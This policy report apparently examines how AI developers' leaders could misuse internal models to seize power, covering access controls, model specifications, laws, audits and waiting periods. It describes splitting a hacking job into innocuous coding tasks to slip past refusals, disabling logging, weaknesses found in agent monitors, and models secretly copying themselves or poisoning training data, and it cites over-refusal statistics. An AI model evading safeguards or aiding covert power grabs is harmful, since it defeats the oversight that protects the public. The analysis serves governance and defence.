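| Exempting anyone from logging | The board's safety committee | The full board | The outside auditor |
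| Changing an internal model's specification | A panel from several departments | The full board | All staff |

A developer could publish its map without waiting for a law or for its rivals, and without revealing what its models can do. Outsiders could then see whether, for example, the power to approve access passed from a director to the chief executive's deputy.

A company might also publish an excellent map and ignore it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the company to give names and dates, a number that outsiders can check (such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them), and evidence that somebody has used or tested the power to stop. They would give that power to a person who does not report to the chief executive. In October 2026, they knew of no developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

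### What developers tell their models about power

A model specification is a developer's written account of how its models should behave, and the developer trains the models to follow it. This training could lead a model to refuse an improper order, as some employees would. Forethought wants developers to train their models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get around the company's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. It also wants models to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup.

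In its constitution, Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if the request "comes from Anthropic itself", according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*. Anthropic compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. It also counts a seizure of power by its own employees among the most catastrophic outcomes it can imagine.

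But Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and says that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that the constitution therefore doesn't govern the models the company supplies to the military. The constitution would also be hard to apply in full to a helpful-only model. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether all of it applies to a general model that the company never releases, such as Model 2.

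OpenAI (2025) wrote its Model Spec for "the models that power OpenAI's products", which seems to exclude purely internal ones. However, OpenAI also promises that "across all deployments" it will not allow its models to be used for large-scale manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". The October 2025 version of the Model Spec doesn't define "deployments", so it is unclear whether the promise covers an executive using an internal model. None of the changes OpenAI listed for August 2026 in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerned power.

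OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive by authority. Root rules, which appear only in the Model Spec and its detailed policies, come first, followed by OpenAI's other rules and system messages, then instructions from developers, then those from users. If the model behaved as intended, an OpenAI executive could not override a root rule by changing a system message, so she would have to change the rule itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change, but a broad group from several departments has to approve it. It would therefore be difficult to change a root rule secretly, as long as those people remain and the model uses the published rules.

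OpenAI doesn't want its models to disobey instructions based on their own judgment of what benefits humanity. It argues that training them to do so would put the company in the position of judging morality for everyone. The worry is reasonable, but a more obedient model is also a weaker check on the company. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz observed that whoever controls the top-level rules could direct the system toward any goal.

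The same problem arises with Anthropic's constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic still has too much to learn to make the document hard to amend yet, but notes that the company does not specify who may amend it. A compromise would be to keep most of it easy to change and require the trust's consent to weaken the part about power.

### How models respond to such requests

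Older models gave in easily to a chief executive. *Do LLMs have a conscience?* tested GPT-4o on 102 fictional corporate dilemmas, in which one option helped a user and the other harmed the user but benefited the company. The model chose to help the user 53.9 per cent of the time. When a notice from the chief executive recommended the harmful option, the model never chose to help the user.

Newer models are better at resisting direct requests. In March 2026 the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five models in *The Dictatorship Eval*, using 138 scenarios based on the methods of authoritarian governments and companies. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent.

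Hall also asked the models for routine changes to software whose authoritarian purpose was obvious from its code. All five complied almost every time. Opus 4.6, for example, added logging to a system designed to give worse answers to the company's critics. Other AI models scored the responses, and Hall had not yet checked their scores against human ratings. The result is still worrying for internal use, because staff mostly ask agents to write code and a leader could break a plan into ordinary programming tasks.

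According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic has since used his scenarios to train and evaluate Claude Opus 4.8, and the model's performance on them improved. Hall wants new scenarios that developers can't see in advance, because a model may learn to pass the ones it was trained on without learning to recognise similar requests. He also thinks that the head of a leading developer will always be able to get around a model's guardrails, and that society needs restraints outside the model.

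*PowerBench* tested 24 American and Chinese models on requests that described a goal but no method. The models refused 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone else, and 41.3 per cent when the target was a whole society. Average refusal rates for requests involving power ranged from 1 to 35 per cent across models. The models were only slightly more likely to refuse users who were already powerful. They refused AI agents more often than people, so a leader who sent requests through an agent might get less help, unless the agent posed as a person.

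These researchers tested models that the public can use, so their results say little about helpful-only models.

### Telling lobbying from a power grab

More refusals would not always be better. *PowerBench* counts any attempt to gain power at someone else's expense as a power grab, which could include seeking a rival's job or a licence that a competitor holds. Its requests involve no illegal methods, so many may deserve help. The models also refused 20.3 per cent of a separate set of sensitive requests that shifted no power.

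Anthropic's constitution suggests judging whether a person is gaining power legitimately by asking whether she uses methods widely accepted as fair, whether courts, elections and the press will still be able to check her power, and whether she acts openly. An executive who asks a model for arguments to put to a legislator passes easily, while one who asks for a letter threatening to expose the legislator's gambling debts fails. A request to find out everything about the legislator's finances is harder to judge, because a lobbyist checking for conflicts of interest might ask the same thing, and the model can't see what the executive will do with the answer.

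Suppose a company's executives and policy staff hold 10,000 sessions a year about laws, elections and rivals, and ten of them serve an illegitimate plan. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the illegitimate sessions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others will flag nine illegitimate sessions and about 500 legitimate ones. That is about ten a week, which a small team could read. If the model instead refused to help in every flagged session, it would block about 500 legitimate sessions to stop nine, and executives would have a good argument for removing its refusals.

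It makes sense for models to refuse clear abuses, such as hacking and blackmail, and for people to review other requests. Human reviewers can connect a question about a legislator's debts with a request three weeks later to draft a letter to him. They would need a way to protect legitimate secrets, because an executive's logs may contain merger plans or legal advice.

### What the companies' own frameworks cover

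Most leading developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 of them in December 2025. None listed misuse by the company's own leaders as a separate danger, although broad headings such as "malicious use" could include it.

| Company | Dangers its framework covered in December 2025 | Rules or reports that reach internal models | Leaders as a threat |
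|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; automated AI research | Its 2026 risk reports discuss models it does not plan to release | Recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including chief executives |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber; AI self-improvement | Requires safeguards during development for "critical" capabilities, whatever the release plans | Not listed |
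| Google DeepMind | The same types of weapons as Anthropic; cyber; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Reviews large internal deployments of models that could automate AI research | Not listed |

Anthropic has acknowledged the problem most clearly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz explains that the company now requires protection against insider threats and recommends that the industry extend it "up to and including the CEO". But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists this industry-wide recommendation separately from the company's own plans. The recommendation also concerns security, so it would help to stop an executive from stealing or altering a model but might do nothing about an executive who used the model with permission.

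Anthropic's risk reports are mainly about dangers other than misuse by its leaders. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company examined whether the model might, on its own initiative, put hidden flaws in code, poison the training data of later models or set up a secret copy of itself inside the company. A leader could order a model to do any of these things. Evidence that the model rarely does them unprompted doesn't establish that it would refuse such an order, but some of the monitoring Anthropic built to catch a model acting on its own would also help catch one following a leader's orders.

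### One request through all the controls

In the invented example at the start, the chief executive wants to defeat a bill and asks for a helpful-only model and 300 agents for a confidential project. At a company with all these controls, the heads of security and safety refuse the helpful-only model because lobbying doesn't require an unrestricted model. The heads of research and finance approve the agents, and the register lists them under her name, with "legislative strategy" as their purpose and an expiry date three months away.

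The agents study votes, speeches and donations. This is lawful, the model helps, and the reviewers have no reason to object.

She then asks the model how to read the committee members' private messages. A model that follows its specification refuses. An aide splits the job into small coding tasks, such as testing a login page and writing a program that copies files. Judging by Hall's results, the model may well do them. But the log lists these tasks under the same project, and a reviewer asks why a legislative strategy needs them.

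Under these controls, the company's leader could still order the staff who run the logging system to switch it off, but the logs would then no longer match the chips' activity. She could ask an engineer to fine-tune the refusals out of a copy of the model, but the heads of security and safety would have to give permission. If she declared an emergency and overruled them, the board and the outside auditor would hear about it that day. She couldn't dismiss the reviewer without the board's consent.

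The directors read the transcripts and order the administrators to suspend her access. This works only if the administrators obey the board rather than her, which the company should have tested in advance. Without the controls, she might have needed help only from her four aides.

If she had stopped at the study of votes and speeches, none of this would have happened, even if the model's advice had been good enough to defeat the bill. If most of the directors had owed their seats to her, as Meta's directors do to Zuckerberg, they could have read the same transcripts and let her continue.

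## What current laws and agreements require of internal use

Laws bind a chief executive even if she may be able to change her company's own rules. By December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had laws on frontier models that apply to at least some internal use, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Lawmakers and officials wrote them mainly to prevent mass deaths, dangerous weapons and models that escape control.

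| Instrument | Does it reach models never released? | Do its risks include a seizure of power by the developer's leaders? | Who receives the information? | What happens on a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, if someone uses the model or its output in the EU | Not by name, though the code covers large-scale manipulation | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
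| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | No | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | Yes during training, less clearly afterwards | No | A committee of the company's own board | Nothing |

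### The European Union

The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, carries the largest fines of the four, but its coverage of internal use is the least certain. In terms the Act borrows from product law, a company places something on the market when it first supplies it to others in the EU, and puts it into service when it supplies it for first use, including its own use. The Act also distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model plus the interface, tools and permissions that let it do work. The Act covers systems in either case, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. A developer could therefore argue that a model it never sells is outside the law.

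Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) finds this argument unpersuasive. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal model can do little useful work until someone connects it to code, tools and computers, so most internal models would count. The Act might also apply if a developer's staff in the EU use the system or if people in the EU use its output. Apollo Research still calls this an open question. Kwon and Casper read the Act in much the same way, but they rely on Apollo's analysis, so their agreement adds little independent support.

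The Act makes an exception for models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Apollo Research thinks the exception is narrow, because the Act contrasts scientific research with research aimed at a product, and EU chemicals law limits the term "scientific research" to controlled work on a laboratory scale. A model deliberately built with a flaw for researchers to study would qualify, but one that helps to build the next commercial model would not, unless the Commission read the exception more broadly.

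However, Recital 97, which guides courts but does not bind them, also exempts a company's own model from the rules for models if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. AI research is arguably essential to a developer's next product, while an executive's private political work is not. The Act may therefore cover the research that extends a company's lead more clearly than a leader's personal use of the model. The exemption would not apply if the leader used the model to spy on people or manipulate voters, because both affect people's rights.

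The Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage "systemic risks", and the code of practice explains how. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act binds both. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last includes using a model to mislead large populations or important decision-makers, which comes closer to covering misuse by a company's leader than anything in the American instruments. Signatories must also look for other risks to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and an AI-enabled power grab would threaten all three. But the Act limits systemic risks to those that can spread at scale "across the value chain", and a lawyer could argue that a model used only by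 a few people inside the company has no value chain.

Regulators may also learn very little about an internal model. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories have to assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, but they must give the Commission a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For an internal model, the Commission mainly gets the company's general safety framework. This is hard to reconcile with Recital 97, since a model that counts as on the market should presumably need the detailed report too. The company also decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment.

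Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their annual revenue under the EU AI Act. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion at its rate of revenue that summer. A fine that large is enough to worry a board, but the Commission would have to find out about the breach, and the courts would have to agree that the Act applies to internal use.

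### California

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, avoids most of this dispute by mentioning internal use directly. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law requires a public report on a new model only when the company releases the model.

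The law does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the threshold could depend on how long staff use a model, how much they use it, or how much the company relies on its work. An executive and four aides with 300 agents would use a model very heavily despite being a small group.

A more serious limit is the definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

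- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes much of what makes a loyal model dangerous. A bloodless takeover could fall outside it because it may cause no deaths and little damage to property. Even a violent takeover could fall outside it. If the leader directs the hacking herself, the model has human oversight, and if the model does what she asks, it has not evaded control.

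Even for the risks that SB 53 covers, the state relies on summaries from companies rather than test results, and nobody independent checks the summaries. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February through further training and new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but the company need not disclose this before its next summary if its own criteria treat each change as minor. Companies must report critical safety incidents sooner, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

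SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A company may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and update the employee monthly on the investigation. They must also share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, but leave out anyone a report accuses, so a chief executive would not receive a complaint about herself.

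The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. An executive's aide or an engineer in a data centre would probably not qualify. A separate California law protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a breach of the law. It would cover someone who reported hacking, but not someone alarmed by a lawful campaign.

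The maximum fine is also small for a company like Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the summer of 2026. Publicity, or an order to answer the attorney general's questions in court, might deter a company more than the fine.

California's rules matter outside the state because others have copied them. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. For example, if the state decided that "extensive" use included a few people directing hundreds of agents, other regulators would have a precedent.

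### New York

The RAISE Act uses almost the same language as SB 53. It also leaves "extensively" undefined and requires regular summaries on internal use. Companies have 72 hours to report most serious incidents, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Large developers must also register with the Department of Financial Services and renew the registration every two years. The state therefore knows which companies to ask, but the register doesn't list the models they use internally.

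New York's law is weaker than California's in two ways. It has no whistleblower protection of its own, although the state's general labour law protects some employees who report illegal or dangerous conduct. It also covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a company based in California could try to avoid the law by keeping an internal model out of New York.

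### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
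2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer could help against a chief executive, because it gives directors information that doesn't come only from her. The first layer is less suited to the problem, because it requires companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways", and a leader who orders a model to read a regulator's messages intends it to do so. The committee's independence would vary between companies, since Musk and Zuckerberg can choose the directors who would sit on it at theirs.

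The accord sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the administration announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

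In early December the companies agreed to their first deadlines with the federal task force that oversees the accord (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. No deadline applies to the auditors' work. The task force had already told companies in October to report rogue behaviour by models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but that instruction does not cover a model that obeys an executive.

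Another federal scheme is even less useful for internal models. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary programme for companies to let the government test new models up to 30 days before public release, according to the law firm King & Spalding. If a company never plans to release a model, that testing period never starts. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the leading companies had agreed to the resulting framework, but that the administration would not publish it, including its list of covered models. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it has any rule for internal use.

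### Bills before Congress

The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. The bill would require large developers to publish how they decide whether to release a model and, separately, "whether to internally utilize" it. They would also have to pay for an annual audit by an organisation with no financial ties to them. The largest developers would face additional assessments by specialist organisations, which would need a Commerce Department licence and would have to prove their independence from the AI industry.

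The bill's audit requirement would fix one of SB 53's main weaknesses, because someone outside the company would check its statements. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same thresholds as California's, 50 people and $1 billion, and covers nearly the same three kinds of conduct. An auditor applying the resulting framework would therefore examine the company's protection against weapons and against models escaping its control, but would have no reason to examine how the chief executive used her own account.

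The bill's list of incidents has a similar gap. It includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, but a company's leader can authorise her own access. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but not a model helping the developer's leaders deceive others. Congress could close much of the gap by expanding the bill's definition of risk to include the unlawful use of a model to gain control over public institutions.

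*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

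An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Kwon and Casper explain that this power might not reach an internal model, because officials can't request the weights of a model they don't know exists, and the bill's ban on deployment without compliance covers only models that leave the developer's custody. A company could break the law for years before a whistleblower or a later release revealed it.

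Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. After Politico published the text on 16 October, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court could hardly reach that conclusion about an internal model if nobody outside the company knew what it could do. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Depending on the new wording, Congress could remove California's requirement to report on internal use without replacing it.

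### A political campaign with a secret model

An executive in San Francisco has an unreleased model that plans political campaigns far better than any model on sale. She and four aides use it to decide which candidates for Congress to support, where to spend money and what to say about their opponents. She orders the safety team to leave its tests of persuasion and strategy out of every report. When journalists ask, she tells them the model is no better than the company's current product.

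The EU's AI Act would probably not apply, because neither the model nor its output is used in the EU. If she planned a campaign in France instead, the code's rules on manipulation could become relevant. The Act also classes AI systems meant to influence voters as high-risk, but it leaves out tools for organising a campaign and handling its logistics if voters are not directly exposed to the output. Much of her planning might fit that exception, though messages the model wrote for voters probably would not.

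Under California's SB 53, an executive's use of an internal model for a political campaign might not count as extensive internal use on its own. If hundreds of researchers also use the model, the company has to assess its catastrophic risks and send the state a summary, but the summary doesn't have to mention politics. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't count the ability to campaign as a catastrophic risk, so the executive can hide that ability without breaking this rule.

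Her legal position would be worse if she instead hid the model's ability to break into computer systems, because that could mislead the state about a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also prohibits false statements about whether a company is following its own published framework. Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation, so an executive there who suppressed the results of manipulation tests and then claimed to be following the framework could break the law. The same conduct might be legal at a company whose framework doesn't mention manipulation. New York's law would have similar effects from January if the model had a link to that state.

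Under the White House Accord, the company has promised to monitor the model's capabilities and report to its board committee on whether the controls work. Ordering staff to suppress test results would undermine that promise. The committee could object if it learned of the order, but the government could not punish the company under the accord.

Older laws, such as American election law, might restrict internal use more than AI laws do. A company may spend without limit on federal campaigns if it acts independently, though it must disclose much of that spending. If an executive gave a candidate campaign plans made with an internal model, the plans could count as a contribution, and companies may not contribute to candidates for Congress. Regulators would then have to put a value on the model's work, which is difficult when the model isn't for sale. They would also have to find out that the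 campaign had used the model's plans, which would be hard because it would look much like any other well-run campaign.

Under company law, executives owe a duty of loyalty to the company. An executive who uses the company's chips for her own political ambitions may breach that duty, and shareholders can sue on the company's behalf. But if she uses the chips to support candidates who oppose a bill that would hurt the company, she can argue that she was serving its interests, and courts usually leave such business decisions to management.

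Her statement to the journalists may be the larger legal risk. At a company with public shareholders, such as Anthropic, a false statement about an important product can be securities fraud, even if it makes the product sound worse than it is, because investors may sell their shares too cheaply. Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud, whatever their job. An aide who knew about the model's hidden abilities might therefore be better protected by this law than by any law written for AI.

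Antitrust law would do little to stop an AI company from influencing the government, because American courts generally protect such efforts from antitrust claims, even when the company wants a law that harms its competitors. The company's business conduct, such as an agreement with a rival to keep strong models off the market, would still be open to challenge.

Computer crime law would matter only if the campaign involved hacking. Breaking into an opponent's email would be a crime, for example, no matter who carried it out. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the main federal law against hacking merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. The executive is entitled to use her own company's model, so her political motive would not make that use a crime under this law.

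Responsibility is less clear when a model breaks into a computer system without an order. According to Duball, a class action over the attack on the software platform Hugging Face accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-access law, and the plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. An executive who had asked for the break-in could not claim that the model acted on its own, but prosecutors would need the log of her request or an aide willing to testify.

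## Outside inspection, waiting periods and shared access

The laws in force rely mostly on companies' own reports. Several proposals from 2026 would go further: they would have outsiders inspect internal use, have companies wait before using a new model for research, or give more people access to the model. Most of the people behind these proposals worry about models that escape control or help build weapons. Measures that work against those dangers may do little to stop a chief executive from misusing a model that works as intended.

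### What a company would disclose

In April 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed four categories of facts that developers should disclose about their internal models. The last column of the table adds what each category could reveal about leaders' power.

| Category | Examples of what the company would disclose | What outsiders could learn about leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from released ones, for example in hacking; scores on a few benchmarks; the share of internal computing that goes to internal models | How large an advantage insiders have |
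| Usage | The tasks models do; how long they work without a person steering them; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | How many people still see the research |
| Safeguards | Monitoring and logging; how the company has tested them | Whether records of internal use exist |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; channels for reporting problems; how many employees have access and how senior they are | Whether a few leaders have exclusive access |

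Charnock and colleagues note that knowing who has access would help outsiders judge how concentrated control has become. But they leave it out of the four disclosures they would ask for first, which are the model behaviours a company watches for, the capability gap, the safeguards and the share of training changes that experts review. That order makes sense if the main worry is a misbehaving model. To assess leaders' power, outsiders should ask about access first. A company could answer easily without revealing trade secrets, for example by stating that 11 people can use a model without refusals and that seven of them are executives.

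The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details in confidence. An executive could still take unrestricted access the day after one report and give it up the day before the next. To prevent this, the company would have to treat each new person with unrestricted access as a significant change.

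Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to spot a false report, because they can't test a model they can't use. The researchers think a company has little reason to lie, since regulators could later use the written record against it. That is plausible if the company expects to answer to regulators for decades, but less so if its leader expects regulators to be unable to act against them. Having to report problems may also discourage a company from looking hard for them.

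### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with roughly an employee's access and can compare the company's reports with its records. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every frontier company to admit such evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for its rivals.

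In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to a METR team, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. The six-person METR team gets company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

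Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR used this kind of access to spend three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents, and found several weaknesses the company had missed. An executive's agents might exploit the same weaknesses to avoid detection, so fixing them also helps guard against misuse by leaders.

It is much less clear that evaluators can see how executives use a model. An ordinary employee can't read the chief executive's sessions, so access modelled on an employee's would not normally include them. The METR team's announced task is to assess Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management, which it could do without learning what the founders ask a model to do. To check on leaders, evaluators would need a list of everyone with unrestricted access, logs of senior staff's model use, and records of how much computing power each project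 uses.

Six evaluators would be enough to read the sessions that a company's leaders hold with internal models. If ten leaders each held 30 sessions a week, and each session took eight minutes to read, one evaluator could read all 300 in a 40-hour week. Projects with hundreds of agents would produce far more text, but automated monitors could select the parts most worth reading.

Anthropic has given up the right to stop METR from publishing. InternetUA reports that the company can still make METR remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, details of model architecture and legally privileged communications. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. However, METR notes that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment of research at the company. METR began that work in August, before Anthropic announced the narrower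 terms, which may explain the difference.

A leader could use the exception for legal privilege by involving the company's lawyers in her project and then arguing that its records were privileged. METR might then be able to tell the public only that the company had removed something and that METR disagreed. An evaluator who suspects a crime needs a way to show the evidence to a court or regulator in confidence.

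Some critics think the arrangement is too weak. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervision because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees, shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and accepts free use of the companies' models. Some of its money came through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

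Two months after SE Gyges wrote this in September, METR publicly questioned one of Anthropic's risk judgments and disclosed the company's redactions, which is some evidence that METR can act independently. But that doesn't answer the point about access, because a leader who feared what the evaluators might find could dismiss them, and the public might learn only that the arrangement had ended.

Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, which would take that option away. But even inspectors with legal powers don't always act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it but had not made it fix the problems in time.

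Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to seize control and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to check. She wants the evidence to be public so that other researchers can help develop standards, instead of relying on the private judgment of a few evaluators.

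Cotra's objection is weaker when the danger comes from a company's leader. An evaluator with the right records needs no new science to find out whether a chief executive has a helpful-only account or has exempted herself from logging. Her intentions for the model are harder to determine, but investigators face the same difficulty in ordinary fraud cases.

### Waiting before a model does research

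In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to pace the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, a set time after training during which a company could not use a new model to develop more capable ones.

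He wants a waiting period because he finds it hard to say where recursive self-improvement begins. Companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, and that successor might build the next, without any person understanding the process. With a waiting period, nobody has to decide how much help from models is too much. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it much longer.

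Anthropic has started with a 14-day waiting period, as an experiment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company may lengthen it. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and protect their weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

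#### How much time a wait would gain

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The model predicts that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this last estimate is slightly too low.

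These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for 60 to 90 days also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

A wait also delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose research goes 1.5 times as fast with the new model. During a 14-day wait, the company does work with the old model that would have taken 14 / 1.5 = 9.3 days with the new one, so the wait delays progress by 4.7 days. In general, a wait of w days delays progress by w × (1 − 1/g) days, where g is how many times as fast research goes with the new model. A 90-day wait delays progress by 30 days if g is 1.5 and by 60 days if g is 3.

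Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the trial hopelessly short. He supposes that Anthropic would build six more generations of models before it lost the ability to stop them, and that all progress would halt during each 14-day wait. The company would then gain 84 days. He intends this as a generous estimate, and the formula above, with g at 1.5, gives only 28 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop unconditionally, and criticises Amodei for making the longer wait conditional on competitors having to do the same.

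Companies could shorten the delay further by arguing that some models don't count. Anthropic's promise covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and the proposed law would cover models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that improved its model slightly every week might claim that no single update was significant. To prevent this, the law could require comparing each update with the last model that completed a waiting period, so that small improvements would add up.

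#### What a wait would do to a leader's advantage

If every developer waits equally long, the leading company stays as many months ahead as before, but its advantage in capability grows more slowly because every developer progresses more slowly. If only the leader waits, its rivals gain on it. Six 14-day waits that delayed the leader by 28 days in total would use up almost a third of a three-month lead. Losing that time would make a power grab by Anthropic's leaders a little harder, but it also gives any leading company a reason to avoid a long wait that its rivals don't share.

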